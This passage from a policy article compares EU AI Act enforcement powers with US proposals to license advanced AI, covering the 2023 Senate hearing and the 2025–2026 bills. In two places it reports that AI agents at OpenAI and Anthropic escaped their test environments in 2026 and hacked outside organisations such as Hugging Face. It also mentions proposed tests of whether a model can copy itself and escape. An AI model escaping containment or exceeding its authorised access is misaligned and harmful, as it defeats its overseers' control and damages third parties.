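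The Omnibus gave the AI Office similar powers over the systems it supervises. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and order a company to give them access to a system. They can also seek daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover from a company that refuses to cooperate. Before the AI Office decides that a company has broken the rules, it must send the company its preliminary findings. The Court of Justice can cancel or change any fine.

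The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its availability and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Under Article 93 the Commission "requests" that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, but it can fine a provider that refuses, so the request works much like an order. According to Stan, the Commission can evaluate a model before release. That would make it more like a gatekeeper, but a provider still does not have to submit its model or wait for an evaluation.

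The Commission would struggle to approve every model. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

The first big test may involve OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at both companies escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. On 6 December, the Commission's official position was still that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

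The Act may not cover these incidents. Research before release is exempt, and lawyers were already disputing what the Act covers in October, as Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the exemption applies, the Commission may have no power under the Act to punish a company for an experiment that went badly wrong, let alone to approve the experiment beforehand.

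### A licence in effect?

A critic could accept all this and still argue that the Act creates a licence in practice. For example, a start-up might want to sell emotion-recognition software in December 2027. It cannot assess its own product because the standards are not ready, so it needs a certificate from a notified body. There may be no body with the right designation, or only one with a long waiting list. The start-up then cannot lawfully sell its product, even though no official has refused it permission. In one respect this is worse than a licensing system, where the start-up would at least have an office to ask for a decision.

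Costs and fines add to the case. A quality management system takes a much larger share of a small firm's income than of Microsoft's. Small developers of general-purpose models also have particular reason to fear fines, because the lower cap for small companies applies only to AI systems. A developer with €4 million in turnover could in theory be fined €15 million. A cautious lawyer might well advise such a company to get informal approval from the AI Office before releasing anything.

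The argument about scarce assessors is convincing for biometrics and some regulated products, because a missing assessor blocks a sale just as a refusal would. But this is still a prediction. The legislators have already postponed the rules once and could do so again, and the exemption for systems already on the market will spare some providers. Team-NB's warning deserves some weight, though its members would benefit from quicker designation.

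The argument about costs is weaker as an argument about licensing. The CV firm can work out what compliance will cost, pay for it and start selling, and no official can turn it down. Compliance may still cost too much for some firms, which is a good reason to criticise the Act, but tax and accounting rules can also cost too much. The €15 million fine is a maximum, and the Commission must keep any fine proportionate. A developer does not break the law merely by releasing a model without asking permission.

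For biometrics, much depends on how many notified bodies the member states designate during 2027, and on whether the standards arrive before they do.

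## How the US licensing proposals differ

Since May 2023, American politicians and executives have proposed several times that powerful AI require a government licence. Most of these schemes target the most capable general-purpose models, which companies may release in the EU without approval. Most would not cover the CV-screening tools and emotion-recognition systems that have to meet the AI Act's heaviest requirements.

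### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Five days after the European Parliament committees voted on their draft, a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard testimony on AI from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) shows that the three witnesses disagreed about what the government should control.

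When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific reforms, Altman proposed controlling the technology through a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Before release, a model would have to pass specified tests, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would audit the results. In his opening statement, Altman spoke of licensing development as well as release, so his scheme would have applied earlier in a model's life than most of the EU's duties do.

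Senator Jon Ossoff asked which AI systems would need a licence. Altman said the easiest threshold to set would be an amount of computing power, which would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as being able to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He did not want to slow down small companies, researchers or open-source projects. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in every area, rather than for what models could do at the time. OpenAI would therefore not have needed one for GPT-4, its best model that spring.

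Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Companies would assess the impact of systems with those uses themselves and attest that they had done so. When Senator Chris Coons asked whether the EU was going in the right direction, Montgomery called the AI Act "very consistent" with this approach. Like the EU, she would classify systems by use and rely on companies to check their own work, so her position was much closer to the EU's than Altman's was. Under pressure from Senator Lindsey Graham, she accepted that some tools might need a licence.

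Marcus modelled his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medicines before they go on sale in the United States. A developer would have to explain why the benefits of its system outweighed the harms, and qualified outsiders would check the argument. He was mainly worried about companies launching products to 100 million people without external review. He suggested that releasing a product to one million or ten million people first might reveal problems while there was still time to fix them. He also wanted an agency that could recall products.

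The senators were divided too. Graham compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody can build without a licence, and Senator Peter Welch agreed. Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme covering such a varied technology, but she also doubted Montgomery's approach, because the same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud. Senator Josh Hawley said that the companies an agency regulates usually end up controlling it, and he preferred to let people sue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that AI companies would outmanoeuvre any agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. The Commission's 36-person evaluation unit could face the same problem.

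Several speakers mentioned the EU, but none described its draft as a licence. Hirono treated it as a weaker alternative to one. Delos Prime's post about EU licensing was already circulating by then, so the hearing didn't start the confusion. Talk of licences in Washington that week may have helped it spread, though.

### Later proposals and Altman's change of position

In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, whose first item was a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. It would have covered developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, developers would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The framework gave GPT-4 as an example of a covered model, so it went further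 than Altman had in May. It was a short outline, and the two senators did not turn it into a licensing law.

Altman had changed his position by May 2025, when he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". This is partly consistent with his 2023 testimony, in which he wanted licences only for future systems above a high threshold. But he had also wanted models to pass tests before release, and had agreed with Graham that an agency should be able to put a company out of business by taking away its licence. The politics had changed too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes OpenAI's earlier open support for licensing and a later federal government that worried about overregulation and opposed state laws on frontier AI (the most advanced models).

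Hawley and Blumenthal tried a different approach in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers of the largest models would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over the information it requested. Releasing a model without doing so would be unlawful, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the bill did not make release depend on a favourable test result.

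### Approval without a licensing law

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the review as voluntary. OpenAI then launched its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, and told the government which partners were taking part. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues this formalised a practice of government approval for releases.

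On the four questions, this review is close to a licence, because OpenAI went to a public authority before release and waited for an answer. But if the review was voluntary, releasing the model without approval would not have been unlawful in itself. A large AI company may still have good reasons not to defy the White House, and without a statute it also has no clear criteria or right of appeal. The review was closer to the supposed EU licence than anything the AI Act requires for a general-purpose model.

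### The bills of 2026

The main bills in Congress would replace this informal practice with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

**The FRONTIER Act** has changed since three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the July version would have the government license inspectors, called "independent verification organisations", rather than developers. Developers would publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the model's release. If a verifier found a product too dangerous, a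 state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which supports the bill.

This resembles the EU's use of notified bodies, except that a notified body can block a sale by refusing a certificate, while under the July bill someone would have to persuade a judge to block it. Trahan's revised version has no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three.

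**The MONITOR Act** is the clearest licensing proposal. Senator Adam Schiff announced it on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing, as under FRONTIER. Hashim and colleagues call it a "full-on licensing regime" that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff cited social media as an example of what happens when Congress leaves technology companies to regulate themselves.

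**The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who had released an outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

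Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act's power as a veto, whereas MONITOR requires approval in every case. But the SAFE AI Act would apply earlier in development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates models, could limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. These powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The EU's Act gives the Commission no such power over research before release. The SAFE AI Act's emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

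A separate draft was under negotiation in the Senate in September. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would let the federal government block models, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and override state AI laws. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would leave stronger state laws in place.

As of 4 December 2026, none of these proposals was law, and only the SAFE AI Act had formal support from both parties. Its only formal Republican supporter was Maloy. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it has not passed will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

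### The case for a licence

The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale argue for licensing in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They object to rules that mostly take effect after someone has been harmed, because victims often have little chance of a remedy. Under their scheme, a developer would have to prove to an agency before release that its system was, among other things, accurate, secure and free of discrimination. The firm with the CV tool would have to show its bias tests to an official before selling the product, rather than just keep them on file in case somebody asked.

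Malgieri and Pasquale saw the EU's proposal as a first attempt to move towards a licensing regime. Theirs is probably the most credible view close to the claim that building AI in the EU requires a licence, but they thought the draft did not go far enough and wanted the EU to strengthen it.

The best argument for licensing the most powerful models is that some harm can't be undone. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups called the risks of the most advanced systems catastrophic and "plausibly existential", and argued that technology companies cannot be allowed to set their own safety rules. They asked for binding government standards and independent evaluation, not for a licence by name, but their points about risk and self-regulation both support one. The EU's powers to restrict a model after release work reasonably well for a chatbot that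 runs on the company's own servers, but are much less useful once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights. Hawley's alternative of lawsuits has the same weakness, and Marcus told him that litigation can take a decade or more.

A licence required only to release a model would not cover dangers that arise before release. The AI agents that escaped at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 did so during testing. Only a scheme that also covers development or internal use, such as Altman's 2023 proposal or the SAFE AI Act, might have prevented that.

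### The case against

At the hearing, Marcus himself warned about regulatory capture, saying that rules could look impressive, achieve little, and be so burdensome that "only the big players can do it". Altman raised the same worry about start-ups and open-source projects, though his company would be among those best able to afford a licence. A high threshold would address much of this concern, because firms below it would not have to deal with the agency. The threshold would need regular updates, however, because a fixed one would gradually cover smaller firms as computing gets cheaper.

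Altman also worried that slow approvals would let China or another country move ahead. The risk depends on how long approval takes. Thirty days is tolerable for most products, but an agency with too few experts could take much longer. Delays also hold back useful products, such as better security tools.

Deciding which models need a licence is also difficult. Computing power is easy to measure in advance, but it is only a rough guide to danger. The 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill set its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The 400-billion-parameter model whose developer would have to notify the Commission, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would fall outside the American bill. It would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the bill's threshold, and it isn't obvious that it would become dangerous somewhere in between. Capabilities are a better guide, but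 nobody can measure them properly until the model exists, so they are a poor basis for deciding who needs permission to train one.

The most serious practical objection may be the lack of good tests. Washington Examiner argues for licensing private verifiers instead of paying CAISI to do the testing because the tests "don't exist yet". Private verifiers might develop them faster, but MONITOR would make release depend on approval in the meantime. A regulator without reliable tests would have to approve models it did not understand or hold back models that might be harmless. The EU has a similar problem because its standards for high-risk systems are late, and it postponed the rules in response.

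### The proposals and the EU rules compared

Under MONITOR, OpenAI's most powerful chatbot would be more likely to need approval than a start-up's emotion recogniser, while in the EU the reverse is true.

| Scheme | Ask a public authority? | When? | Unlawful without a yes? | Can the permission be withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's 2023 proposal | Yes, a new agency | Before development and release, above a threshold | Yes | Yes |
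| MONITOR Act | Yes, though independent organisations do the testing | Before release | Yes | The government could block dangerous models |
| EU internal control | No, the provider assesses itself | Before release | No | There is none, but authorities can order the system off the market |
| EU notified-body assessment | Usually no, the body is often private | Before release | Yes | Yes |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | No, but providers of the largest models must notify the Commission | Sometimes before training ends | No | There is none, but the Commission can restrict the model |
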